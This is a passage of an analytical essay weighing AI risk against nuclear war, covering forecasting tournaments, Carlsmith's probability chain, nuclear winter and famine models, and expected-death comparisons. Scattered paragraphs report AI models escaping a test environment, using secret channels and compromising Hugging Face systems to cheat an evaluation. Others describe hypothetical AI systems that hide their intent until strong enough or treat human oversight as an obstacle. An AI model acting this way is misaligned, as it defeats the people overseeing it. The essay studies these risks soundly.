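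AI has no comparable base rate. Systems that could take control from humanity either do not exist yet or are very new, so the decades without a catastrophe since the first computers cannot be used to estimate their risk. Forecasters could use a similar class of events instead, but the estimate would depend on which class they chose. The risk looks small if AI is compared to past inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, and large if it is compared to the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for other species.

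The best-known alternative is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which splits one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and pursues goals becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
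| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that is unsafe but still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10 per cent. Small changes to the steps change the total a lot. It rises to nearly 13 per cent if the first five each gain ten percentage points and the last becomes certain, and falls to 1.6 per cent if all six lose ten points.

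*Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that most AI doomsday scenarios rely on compounding assumptions. Setting out an argument as a chain of steps makes those assumptions visible, but it can also understate the risk. Few people like to assign a step 99 per cent, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to shrink the product even if the danger hasn't changed. Carlsmith's chain works much like a fault tree and can likewise miss routes to catastrophe, since it leaves out engineered pandemics and wars over AI. The nuclear version has better data for its early steps, but both end in a judgement about something nobody has seen.

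Evidence from current AI systems can support some of the steps behind the AI estimates. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, communicated over secret channels and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, uses the episode to ask how anyone could have deterred them. The episode is good evidence that a system can pursue a high score by means its developers did not intend, but much weaker evidence that a system would seek lasting power or could hold on to it against human resistance. Researchers can repeat such tests many times, which nobody can do with a nuclear crisis, but they cannot test how a far more capable system would behave once people were unable to correct it.

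Forecasters have tried to bridge that gap with events they can observe sooner. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 nearer-term questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk. A newer project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, has AI systems forecast AI disasters of different sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds lost. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that people can observe the smaller disasters, which may be informative about the larger ones. That seems reasonable for misuse, where small and large attacks have similar causes. It works less well for an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to overpower people, because there might be no small disasters first.

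### How the 2022 forecasts have scored

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions now have answers, which allows a partial test of its forecasters. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened on three standard tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

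| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes another such case. Forecasters in a 2021 contest expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, but it scored 50.3 per cent.

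Forecasts over shorter periods have since improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with results on five tests related to AI research. The forecasts were almost exactly right on two of them. On one of these, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 per cent and the best score was 40.7 per cent. The forecasts were too low for cybersecurity and computer use, and too high for fixing software bugs.

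The superforecasters' long-run AI risk figure in the tournament was probably also too low, by their own reasoning. Their median for extinction rose about fourfold when they assumed AGI by 2070, so correcting their view of AI progress might raise it by a similar amount. It would still be well below the AI experts' figure. The rest of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do.

The scores do not show who is right about that. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. Group medians were much more accurate than individuals, which is a reason to prefer them to any one person's guess. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about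 long-run risk, so reweighting the participants by their scores would barely change the results.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes a similar problem in forecasts of AGI. Skill at short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones, and there is no evidence on how to weigh knowledge of AI against skill at forecasting. The report rates trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and predictions of a particular year as weak ones. Language models drafted most of the report, and RAND staff checked it.

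Nuclear forecasters face a version of this problem too. Under a standard scoring rule, the penalty is the square of the error, so if no attack happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance loses 0.0001 points and one who gave it 0.1 per cent loses 0.000001. It would take a very long time to tell from such scores which forecaster was better informed.

### Are the percentages meaningful at all?

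In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Gunitsky, a political scientist, responded that such figures confuse risk with uncertainty. Risk here means that the distribution of outcomes is known, as in a lottery, while uncertainty means that there are no past cases from which to build one. He argues that existential threats are uncertain in this sense, so putting a percentage on them creates "an illusion of precision". His objection is aimed at AI, but it applies equally to nuclear extinction.

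Gunitsky accepts using the numbers if everybody understands them as subjective levels of confidence, which is essentially the Bayesian position. For a Bayesian, a probability describes how strongly a person expects something, and so which bets that person should accept. It does not require a long series of similar events. A funder who refuses to give numbers must still divide a budget, and the division implies a view of the odds, which other people can check if the funder states it. For example, if a million dollars would cut either danger by the same fraction, and the two outcomes are equally bad, giving it all to nuclear work makes sense only for someone who thinks the nuclear outcome is at least as likely.

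*My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) gives its estimate to two decimal places, which is absurdly precise for a measurement. But Robins's stated aim was to make every assumption explicit, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the estimate changes.

I think the better complaint is that a single number hides how much evidence stands behind it.

Two people can both estimate a risk at 5 per cent, one after studying a long record and the other by guessing. They should accept the same bet today, but new evidence should change the guesser's estimate much more. Harford adds that even an accurate forecast can be useless. He describes a computer maker that carefully forecast the demand for computing power without asking whether customers would want mainframes or laptops. But a funder choosing between two dangers needs at least a rough ratio between them, so the practical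 problem is how to compare a well-supported estimate with a poorly supported one.

### How much to discount a shaky estimate

Suppose a funder reads that two dangers each have a 5 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity this century. The funder has heard many predictions of doom, including some of those Mueller lists, and starts out sceptical. Before reading any estimate, the funder's middle guess for a danger of this kind is 0.1 per cent, give or take a factor of 10. The sensible response is to settle somewhere between the starting guess and the published estimate, and closer to the estimate if it is reliable. Working in powers of ten,

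weight on the estimate = (spread of starting guess)² / ((spread of starting guess)² + (typical error of estimate)²)

The numbers in this example are all invented. The starting guess has a spread of one power of ten. The firm estimate is typically off by half a power of ten, or a factor of about 3, and the shaky one by a full power of ten.

| Estimate | Published | Weight | Adjusted middle guess | Adjusted average |
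|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 5% | 0.8 | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Shaky | 5% | 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Scepticism cuts the middle guess roughly in half for the firm estimate and to a seventh for the shaky one. But a funder who wants to save the most lives on average needs the last column, which averages over all the values the risk might have. The shaky estimate leaves more room for the risk to be very large, which raises its average more. The firm estimate is over three times as high as the shaky one by the middle guess, but only about one and a half times as high by the average.

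The discount matters most for extinction, where the superforecasters' average estimate for AI is about five times their estimate for nuclear war. With a starting guess of 0.01 per cent, treating the nuclear estimate as firm and the AI estimate as shaky reduces that ratio to 2.7, and reduces Ord's from 100 to about 11. However, there is no record on which to base the nuclear extinction estimate either, so it should probably count as shaky too. The ratios are then 2.3 and 10.

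A funder with a lower or more confident starting guess would discount the estimate further. But the calculation assumes that an uncertain estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and the forecasters whose AI predictions have been scored so far mostly erred by expecting too little progress.

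## How many people would a nuclear war kill, and could it kill everyone?

Both the superforecasters and the nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament expected most nuclear catastrophes to leave survivors. Judging whether they were right requires tracing the damage from the explosions through fire, soot, cooling and crop failure to famine. The explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and scientists understand them fairly well. Famine could kill billions, but the estimates depend on steps that nobody has observed at close to the necessary scale.

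### Blast, heat and fallout

The most common warhead on Russia's intercontinental missiles has a yield of 800 kilotons, equivalent to 800,000 tonnes of TNT. According to 80,000 Hours, if one hit New York, nearly everyone within 2.5 km would die. Most homes would collapse out to 6.5 km, and people in direct view of the explosion would suffer third-degree burns out to about 10 km. The death toll could reach 2 million.

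Radioactive fallout can stay lethal for days or weeks and would kill additional people downwind, especially if warheads exploded near the ground. It would probably cause only a small share of the total deaths, though. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the abstract of a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, says explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental damage and the breakdown of society could then kill ten times as many as the explosions.

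The highest estimate of direct deaths in the scenarios below is 360 million, under 5 per cent of today's world population. A war on that scale would cross the 10 per cent threshold for a global catastrophe only if hunger, disease and disorder killed more people than the weapons did.

### From burning cities to soot

The heat of a nuclear explosion sets fire to whatever can burn nearby, and the blast starts more fires in the wreckage. If there is enough fuel, these fires can merge into a firestorm, which sends up a powerful column of hot air. With less fuel, the wind may instead drive lines of fire across the ground, and the smoke tends to stay lower.

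How long smoke stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling usually remove soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 km up, has almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so soot there can block sunlight for years. Sunlight also warms the dark particles, which lifts them higher.

The amount of soot that gets there is a product of five quantities:

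soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned × share of the soot that rises high enough

Moderate disagreements about each quantity can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the total. Two published estimates of the soot that reaches the stratosphere per kiloton of explosive power differ by a factor of 68. A difference of just under a factor of three in each of four of the five quantities, all in the same direction, would produce a gap that large.

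Historical fires give limited guidance. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, warns that building materials, city layouts and fire safety have changed since the great urban fires. Researchers don't know how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much soot rain would remove as the smoke rises. The blast can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering wreckage that later starts larger fires.

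Wildfires provide some evidence about the last step. Sunlight lifted smoke from the fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 high into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. But those fires produced at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, which is 1/250 of the amount in the smallest nuclear winter scenario below. They show that sunlight can lift smoke this high, but not how much soot a burning city would supply.

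### The dispute over a small war

The best-known disagreement is about a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized warheads (15 kilotons each) over cities. Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Toon and their colleagues have modelled this war several times since 2007. They found temperatures would fall by about 1 to 2°C and take 3 to 10 years to recover, depending on the model. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, modelled the same exchange and found a drop of 0 to 0.5°C, mostly limited to the polar regions.

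Ross (2025) notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that existing studies largely agree that the planet would cool substantially if a lot of soot rose high enough. They disagree mainly about the fires. Earlier work had assumed how much soot would rise and where it would start. Reisner's team simulated the fire itself and found that it would produce less soot and lift less of it high enough to cause this cooling.

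Robock, Toon and a co-author replied in 2019 that the simulated fire burned in a lightly built suburb modelled on Atlanta. They argued that the crowded cities of India and Pakistan have far more fuel per square metre, which makes firestorms more likely. The Los Alamos team ran its model again with more fuel and still found that little soot reached the stratosphere. One possible reason, which the National Academies list among the open questions, is that a very dense fire runs short of oxygen.

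Some of this could be measured. Toon's abstract suggests using satellite data on building types and volumes to estimate how much fuel cities contain. It also says there are no measurements of smoke from burning buildings. Such measurements would show how much of the smoke is the dark soot that absorbs sunlight.

Few independent groups have studied how much a nuclear war would cool the planet. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors (Ruhl, 2023), lists the studies. 80,000 Hours counts nine, six of which have Robock or Toon as an author. A separate group reached broadly similar results in 2016, but it had funding from Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons. The US energy and defence departments paid for the Los Alamos work. Ross argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, which would be harder to defend if nuclear winter were likely to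 be severe. Many of the university scientists believe their findings weaken the case for a first strike. These motives are a good reason to want more groups working on the problem, but they aren't evidence about how a city would burn.

80,000 Hours guesses that the true effect of the 100-warhead war is somewhere between the two teams' results. Even if the Los Alamos result is right for that war, it is much weaker evidence about a war with thousands of larger warheads.

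### From cooling to famine

The main recent estimate of famine deaths comes from a 2022 study led by Lili Xia of Rutgers, with Robock and Toon among the co-authors. Her team used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have for each of six amounts of soot.

| War | Warheads on cities | Yield of each | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | Without food after two years |
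|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 | 15 kt | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 15 kt | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 50 kt | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 100 kt | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 | 100 kt | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US and allies–Russia | 4,400 | 100 kt | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

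The last column shows how many people would starve by the end of the second year if everyone else received just enough food to live. The study used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, of whom the largest war would starve about 80 per cent. The dispute with Los Alamos is about how much soot each war would produce. If Reisner is right, the smaller wars would produce much less soot, but Xia's estimates of what a given amount of soot would do could still be correct.

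In the smallest scenario, world production of calories from the main crops would fall by 7 per cent over the first five years, more than in any year since records began in 1961. It would fall by up to 50 per cent with 47 million tonnes of soot and by about 90 per cent with 150 million. With 150 million tonnes, temperatures would drop at least as far as in the coldest part of the last ice age. The cooling would last about a decade and be worst in the first few years.

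Famine could be worst in countries that took no part in the war. If a war between India and Pakistan produced 27 million tonnes of soot, food production would fall by less than 10 per cent in those two countries but by 30 to 86 per cent in nuclear-armed states further north, such as China, Russia and the United States. Crops in these northern states already grow in conditions that are nearly too cold for them. Fish catches would fall less than harvests, but the sea supplies too few calories to make up for the lost crops.

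Some of the assumptions make these wars larger than current arsenals suggest. India and Pakistan together have about 360 warheads, fewer than the 500 used in their largest modeled war. In the modeled war with Russia, 4,400 warheads all hit cities, and that is more warheads than are deployed worldwide. The National Academies think a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. Their baseline for a large war has 2,000 warheads, and they want future studies to include a realistic mix of urban and other targets.

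Human behaviour matters at least as much. Xia's team calculated its figures by assuming that countries would stop trading food, stored food would run out in the first year, and farmers wouldn't switch to hardier crops. The team also tested a much more hopeful case, in which people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted no food at home and shared food evenly across the world. There would then be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. With that much soot, cooling could therefore kill anywhere from almost nobody to 2.5 billion people, depending on how governments and farmers responded. Ruhl concludes that researchers are fundamentally speculating about questions such as whether countries would hoard food or share it.

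A war could also cause famine without much cooling. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that even a limited exchange could sharply raise food prices and cause water and power systems to fail far from the explosions. Xia's estimates leave out this kind of damage in the warring countries. 80,000 Hours guesses that famine after the war with 100 small warheads might kill up to 2 billion people, about eight times Xia's figure, though its middle guess is much lower.

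### What has changed since 2025

The National Academies review found that uncertainty was greatest about the fires and how people would respond. It recommended that different groups run their models on the same scenarios so the results could be compared. The review did no modelling of its own, produced no new death toll, left out fallout, and did not choose between the rival teams. Toon wrote in an October 2026 abstract that no federal agency had yet developed a research programme.

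A nuclear war could also increase exposure to ultraviolet light by damaging the ozone layer. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) describes new modelling that Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented at a conference in Vienna. Her team found that a relatively small war between India and Pakistan could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia, because smoke released in the tropics does more harm to ozone. This damage would make recovery harder, but the National Academies caution that earlier ozone studies handled the chemistry of smoke poorly.

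The United Nations has appointed a panel of 21 scientists to assess the effects of a nuclear war, from climate and radiation to farming and public health. The panel's report is due in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel was still working in November 2026, when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) introduced a collection of papers meant to help bring such research into policy.

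The Japan Times reported that Masao Tomonaga, the panel's co-deputy chair and a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bombing, hopes to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Existing research gives little support to that claim if it is taken literally.

### Why some people would probably survive

Explosions alone could not kill everyone. If an 800-kiloton warhead kills nearly everyone within 2.5 km, its lethal area is about 20 square kilometres. The world has roughly 3.5 million square kilometres of urban land, so 80,000 Hours estimates that destroying all of it would take about 175,000 such warheads. There are about 12,187 warheads today, many of them much smaller. Even if each yielded 800 kilotons and their lethal areas did not overlap, they would cover only about 7 per cent of urban land, and around 45 per cent of people live outside urban areas. Fallout is also unlikely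 to kill all the survivors, because many places would receive little of it, especially in the southern hemisphere.

Nuclear winter is the more plausible route to extinction. In Xia's largest scenario, most countries could keep less than a quarter of their people alive to the end of the second year. But even a 90 per cent loss leaves survivors, and some countries would do much better. Australia's production of major crops and sea fish rises by 24 per cent in the second year of that scenario. The exact figure deserves some caution, because part of the increase comes from modelling all Australian wheat as spring wheat, which does well in the cooler weather.

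New Zealand is the other obvious refuge. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how the country could feed itself with frost-resistant crops at several levels of soot. It assumes all trade ends, even with Australia, and ignores stocks of milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export. 80,000 Hours cites research finding that New Zealand could probably grow enough food for its people to survive. Keeping farms running without imported fuel and spare parts might be harder than growing the crops. Xia's team also expects refugees to arrive in Australia and New Zealand.

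Unequal access to food would be terrible for most people but would make extinction less likely. With 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, the world would produce about 1,080 calories per person per day, even if households wasted nothing and people ate all the edible crops now fed to animals. An average person needs about 1,140 to stay alive at rest, so if everyone received the same share for long enough, they would all starve. In practice, some countries would have a surplus and others almost nothing.

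Humanity could avoid extinction with very few survivors. Some participants in the 2022 tournament argued that island communities and isolated tribes could easily keep the population above 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction. One of their examples, Antarctica, is a poor one because the roughly 5,000 people who spend the summer there depend on food from elsewhere, but the general argument doesn't rely on it. Research by Luisa Rodriguez suggests that humanity would be fairly likely to survive even if 99.9 per cent of people died, leaving about 8 million. Whether those people could rebuild is a separate question.

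Even scientists who expect a severe nuclear winter have put the chance of extinction very low. Luke Oman, who wrote a 2007 paper with Robock on the 150-million-tonne scenario, guessed that the chance of that scenario killing everyone was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Two colleagues he asked replied "very close to 0" and "very low probability". Toon's abstract makes a more alarming comparison, with the asteroid impact 66 million years ago that led to the extinction of about 75 per cent of known species. But the abstract describes the impact as more extreme, and by one estimate the impact produced 15 billion tonnes of soot, a hundred times as much as in Xia's largest scenario.

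These arguments apply to today's arsenals. 80,000 Hours calculates that the world could have over 100,000 warheads by 2050 if China built them as fast as the Soviet Union did between 1950 and 1985, and the United States and Russia kept pace, though it thinks this is unlikely. A war with that many weapons would carry a higher risk of extinction, particularly if countries also fought it in the southern hemisphere.

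### Six in a trillion

Vasco Grilo, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, tried in 2024 to put a number on all this. He estimated that the chance of nuclear war causing human extinction in any given year up to 2050 is about 6 in a trillion. Among the 11 estimates that 80,000 Hours lists, his is by far the lowest. He began by multiplying three probabilities:

| Step | Probability | Basis |
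|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year | 1.31% | A 29% forecast for the period before 2050 on Metaculus, a prediction website |
| The world then cannot produce enough food | 4.22% | A simulation of how many warheads hit cities and how much soot they produce |
| Humanity then dies out | 0.0001% | A typical mammal species lasts about a million years |
| All three | 0.000000055% | |

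For the second step, Grilo assumed that the world would run short of food only above about 84 million tonnes of soot, because people could waste less and eat crops now fed to animals. His simulation also used forecasts in which most nuclear wars were small, with only an 11 per cent chance that a war would involve more than 1,000 detonations.

The product is about 5.5 in 10 billion. Grilo then combined it with a second estimate, of 6.4 in 100 trillion, for the yearly chance that a war of any kind would kill everyone. This came from 111 statistical models of deaths in past wars. He took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product:

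√(5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 5.93 × 10⁻¹²

An ordinary average of the two numbers would be 47 times higher than the average used. The third step in the table has an even larger effect, dividing the answer by a million.

In comments on the calculation, one critic objected that a million years is how long mammal species last in general, not how long they last while starving. Giving humanity a typical species' one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction after a worldwide crop failure seems to imply that the failure adds no danger. Grilo answered that humans are normally much safer than other mammals and that a food shortage would reduce them to the position of a typical species. That avoids the contradiction but includes no evidence for the number, which is based on species that are not typically living through a decade of darkness and failed harvests.

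Another critic argued that the whole model could be wrong. To justify a probability of 6 in a trillion, someone should be able to make about 170 billion independent predictions with that much confidence and expect to be wrong only once. The critic compared the calculation to the models banks used for mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave absurdly low probabilities for what then happened. When a model gives a very low risk, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the model leaves something out.

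Grilo replied that ignorance could make the estimate too high as well as too low, and that he had already meant his one-in-a-million figure to allow for unknown dangers. He said his model would have to miss 99.9998 per cent of the risk for the superforecasters' estimate to be right. His critic did not find that surprising, because the model's estimate was so close to zero.

The critics are more convincing about how to use Grilo's estimate. Suppose, with invented odds, that someone thinks the model is 99 per cent likely to be right and 1 per cent likely to have missed something that makes the true risk one in a million a year. Their overall estimate should then be about 1 in 100 million a year, roughly 1,700 times Grilo's figure. That risk is still very small, but a figure as low as Grilo's requires more confidence in the model than anyone can have about a war that has never happened.

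80,000 Hours' earlier profile, *Nuclear war*, put the direct existential risk over the next hundred years at less than 0.01 per cent and the indirect risk about ten times higher. The charity's newer profile puts the total at around 0.01 per cent and guesses that indirect effects are no more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than direct ones, which implies a direct risk of at least 0.005 per cent. Grilo's yearly figure comes to 0.00000006 per cent over a century. Even with Oman's higher guess for the third step, Grilo's method would give only about 0.0005 per cent. The method would reach 0.01 per cent if the chance of humanity dying out after a worldwide food failure were about 1 in 550.

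The choice of estimate affects the size of AI's lead over nuclear war as an extinction risk much more than it affects which ranks higher. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38 per cent. That is about five times their own figure for nuclear war and 38 times the 0.01 per cent that 80,000 Hours gives for nuclear war, although the definitions and deadlines differ slightly. Some of Grilo's critics agree that direct extinction is a poor reason to work on nuclear war. They think most of its long-term danger lies in what would happen to the world afterwards if people survived.

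### Would an AI catastrophe leave survivors?

The death toll of a nuclear war is limited because the weapons run out and the soot eventually clears. Most people in remote places would be safe, partly because nobody would have a reason to attack them. An AI catastrophe might have no such limit if the system, or the people using it, kept trying to kill whoever was left.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) observes that to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment where humans live, and overcome their ability to learn about the threat and respond. A sufficiently capable opponent could work on both problems by searching for refuges, changing its methods when one failed, and building more weapons between attacks. It would not need to want people dead. The review describes an AI system that treats human oversight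 as an obstacle and then changes the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, without concern for whether humans survive, and a shelter in New Zealand would offer little protection against such changes.

People could also use AI to design diseases that spread to places no missile would target. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a scenario in which a germ with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone notices. But they also cite research that rates the chance of human extinction from an engineered disease alone as extremely low, because some people might be isolated or immune. The case for extinction is stronger if an attacker could release several diseases and then go after the survivors by other means.

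Sceptics reply that this assumes the most doubtful part of the argument, that an AI system would have both the power and the motive to pursue everyone. A system seeking control might have little reason to spend resources hunting scattered groups who could not threaten it. It might also need people. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has studied past extinctions and found that a common cause was a new species that did not depend on the species that died out and that they had no chance to adapt to. AI currently depends on humans to run its power stations, chip factories and mines, so a system that killed everyone too early would soon stop working. That protection would disappear if machines learned to do all this work.

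Grilo is sceptical that either nuclear war or AI would cause human extinction. He thinks past deaths in wars and terrorist attacks give strong reason to doubt that an AI-assisted war or attack would kill everyone, and he worries more that AI systems would gradually outcompete humans. He estimates the risk of extinction from AI at 0.001 per cent a year, about a hundredth of the yearly rate implied by Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. This is still 1.7 million times his estimate for nuclear war, but most of that ratio comes from how low his nuclear estimate is, and his critics think it is far too low.

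The difference is smaller in the tournament forecasts. Both the superforecasters and the specialists thought an AI catastrophe was several times more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction, but that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors.

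## Which danger threatens more people alive today?

The case for putting AI first rests largely on concern for future generations. Someone who gives them no weight, or doubts that anyone can do much for them, can instead compare how many people alive today each danger is likely to kill. By that measure, a war that kills two billion people is about a quarter as bad as extinction.

### Expected deaths and the break-even rule

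The basic calculation has two inputs:

expected deaths = chance of the catastrophe × average deaths if it happens

The average death toll has to account for all the ways a catastrophe could go. If nine out of ten nuclear wars would kill 500 million people and the tenth would kill 5 billion, the average is 950 million, nearly double the usual toll.

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a given risk of war is as bad for them as this risk of extinction:

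break-even chance of extinction = chance of war × average deaths in the war / 8.2 billion

A 5 per cent chance of a war that kills 1 billion people means 50 million expected deaths, about as many as a 0.6 per cent chance of human extinction. Anyone who accepts those nuclear figures and thinks AI is more than 0.6 per cent likely to kill everyone should consider AI the larger threat to people alive today. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI specialists put that likelihood at 3 per cent, well above the threshold, while the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent was below it.

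That comparison leaves out AI catastrophes with survivors. To include them, suppose that a catastrophe short of extinction kills the same average share of humanity, *d*, whether its cause is nuclear weapons or AI. The superforecasters' medians then give

share expected to die from nuclear weapons = 0.074% + 3.926% × *d*

share expected to die from AI = 0.38% + 1.75% × *d*

Expected deaths from the two are equal when *d* is 14 per cent, so nuclear weapons account for more unless the average catastrophe is only slightly above the tournament's 10 per cent threshold. If *d* is 20 per cent, nuclear weapons account for about 70 million expected deaths and AI for 60 million. These forecasters therefore seem to have thought nuclear war slightly more dangerous to people alive today, even though they thought AI five times as likely to cause extinction. The specialists' medians imply more expected deaths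 from AI whatever *d* is, with about 390 million from AI and 170 million from nuclear weapons at 20 per cent.

Subtracting one median from another is crude, so nuclear war's small lead in the superforecasters' forecasts is close to a tie. But the calculation shows that the dispute over nuclear extinction matters little here. If Grilo is right that the chance of nuclear extinction is almost zero, rather than the superforecasters' 0.074 per cent, the nuclear total falls only from 70 million deaths to 64 million.

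### Low, middle and high cases

The next table combines estimates for the period to 2100. The nuclear chances come from the superforecasters, the tournament's nuclear experts and 80,000 Hours. The AI chances come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel. The low and high AI cases use the panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress. The middle case is 6 per cent, halfway between the 4 and 8 per cent from a rough blend of the panel's scenarios.

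The death tolls are more speculative. The average toll for nuclear war ranges from just over the 10 per cent threshold to roughly the famine toll in Xia's largest war. For AI, the three cases assume that one catastrophe in six, five or four ends in extinction, and that the others kill as many people as a nuclear war does in the same case.

| Case | Chance, nuclear | Average deaths | Expected deaths | Chance, AI | Average deaths | Expected deaths |
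|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 0.9 billion | 36 million | 2% | 2.1 billion | 42 million |
| Middle | 8% | 2 billion | 160 million | 6% | 3.2 billion | 190 million |
| High | 10% | 5 billion | 500 million | 10% | 5.8 billion | 580 million |

The estimated danger from AI is about a fifth higher than that from nuclear war in every row, but this gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. Combining the high case for AI with the low case for nuclear war makes AI 16 times as dangerous, while the opposite combination makes nuclear war 12 times as dangerous.

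Changing a single input in the middle case is often enough to reverse the order.

| Change to the middle case | Nuclear deaths | AI deaths | Larger danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe is 4%, not 6% | 160 million | 130 million | Nuclear |
| One AI catastrophe in 20 ends in extinction, not one in five | 160 million | 140 million | Nuclear |
| AI catastrophes with survivors kill 0.9 billion, not 2 billion | 160 million | 140 million | Nuclear |
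| A nuclear war kills 3 billion, not 2 billion | 240 million | 190 million | Nuclear |
| Chance of nuclear catastrophe is 4%, not 8% | 80 million | 190 million | AI |
| Chance of AI catastrophe is 10%, not 6% | 160 million | 320 million | AI |

The estimated death toll of an AI catastrophe with survivors may be the least reliable of these inputs. Estimates for nuclear war can at least draw on Xia's crop models, though the amount of soot they assume is disputed. The toll from AI could be that of a bad pandemic or of something nobody has described yet.

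Counting deaths also leaves out the possibility that everyone survives but humans permanently lose control to AI. People alive today could care a great deal about that, so a death count probably understates the danger of AI even for them.

### Whether the harm comes in 2030 or 2080

The tables use 8.2 billion potential victims regardless of when the catastrophe happens. But by 2080 most of today's adults will have died of other causes, and the rest will be old. A later catastrophe would therefore kill fewer of the people alive today, and those it killed would lose fewer years of life.

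A simple model gives an idea of how much less. Suppose people's ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80 and everyone dies at 80. After *t* years, a share (80 − *t*)/80 of today's people are still alive, and they have (80 − *t*)/2 years left on average. Multiplying the two gives the cost of extinction in that year for each person alive today:

years of life lost = (80 − *t*)² / 160

In the model, people would lose an average of 36 years of life if extinction came in 2030, and about 4 if it came in 2080. The real population is younger than the model's, so the true drop is less steep but still large.

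The effect on the ranking depends on when each danger is likely to strike. The 2026 panel puts half of this century's AI risk before 2050, whether progress is slow or rapid. If nuclear risk stays constant from now to 2100, only a third of it falls before 2050. If the risk is spread evenly within each period of the forecasts, people alive today would lose about a quarter more years of life in an AI catastrophe than in a nuclear catastrophe that kills the same share of humanity. In the middle case, that raises AI's lead from about 1.2 times to 1.5 times.

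In 2022, by contrast, the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was fifty times as likely as an AI one before 2030, when people alive today have the most to lose. On this measure, nuclear war deserves more weight from someone who still expects dangerous AI to arrive late in the century than from someone who expects it within ten years.

### The Lancet Commission

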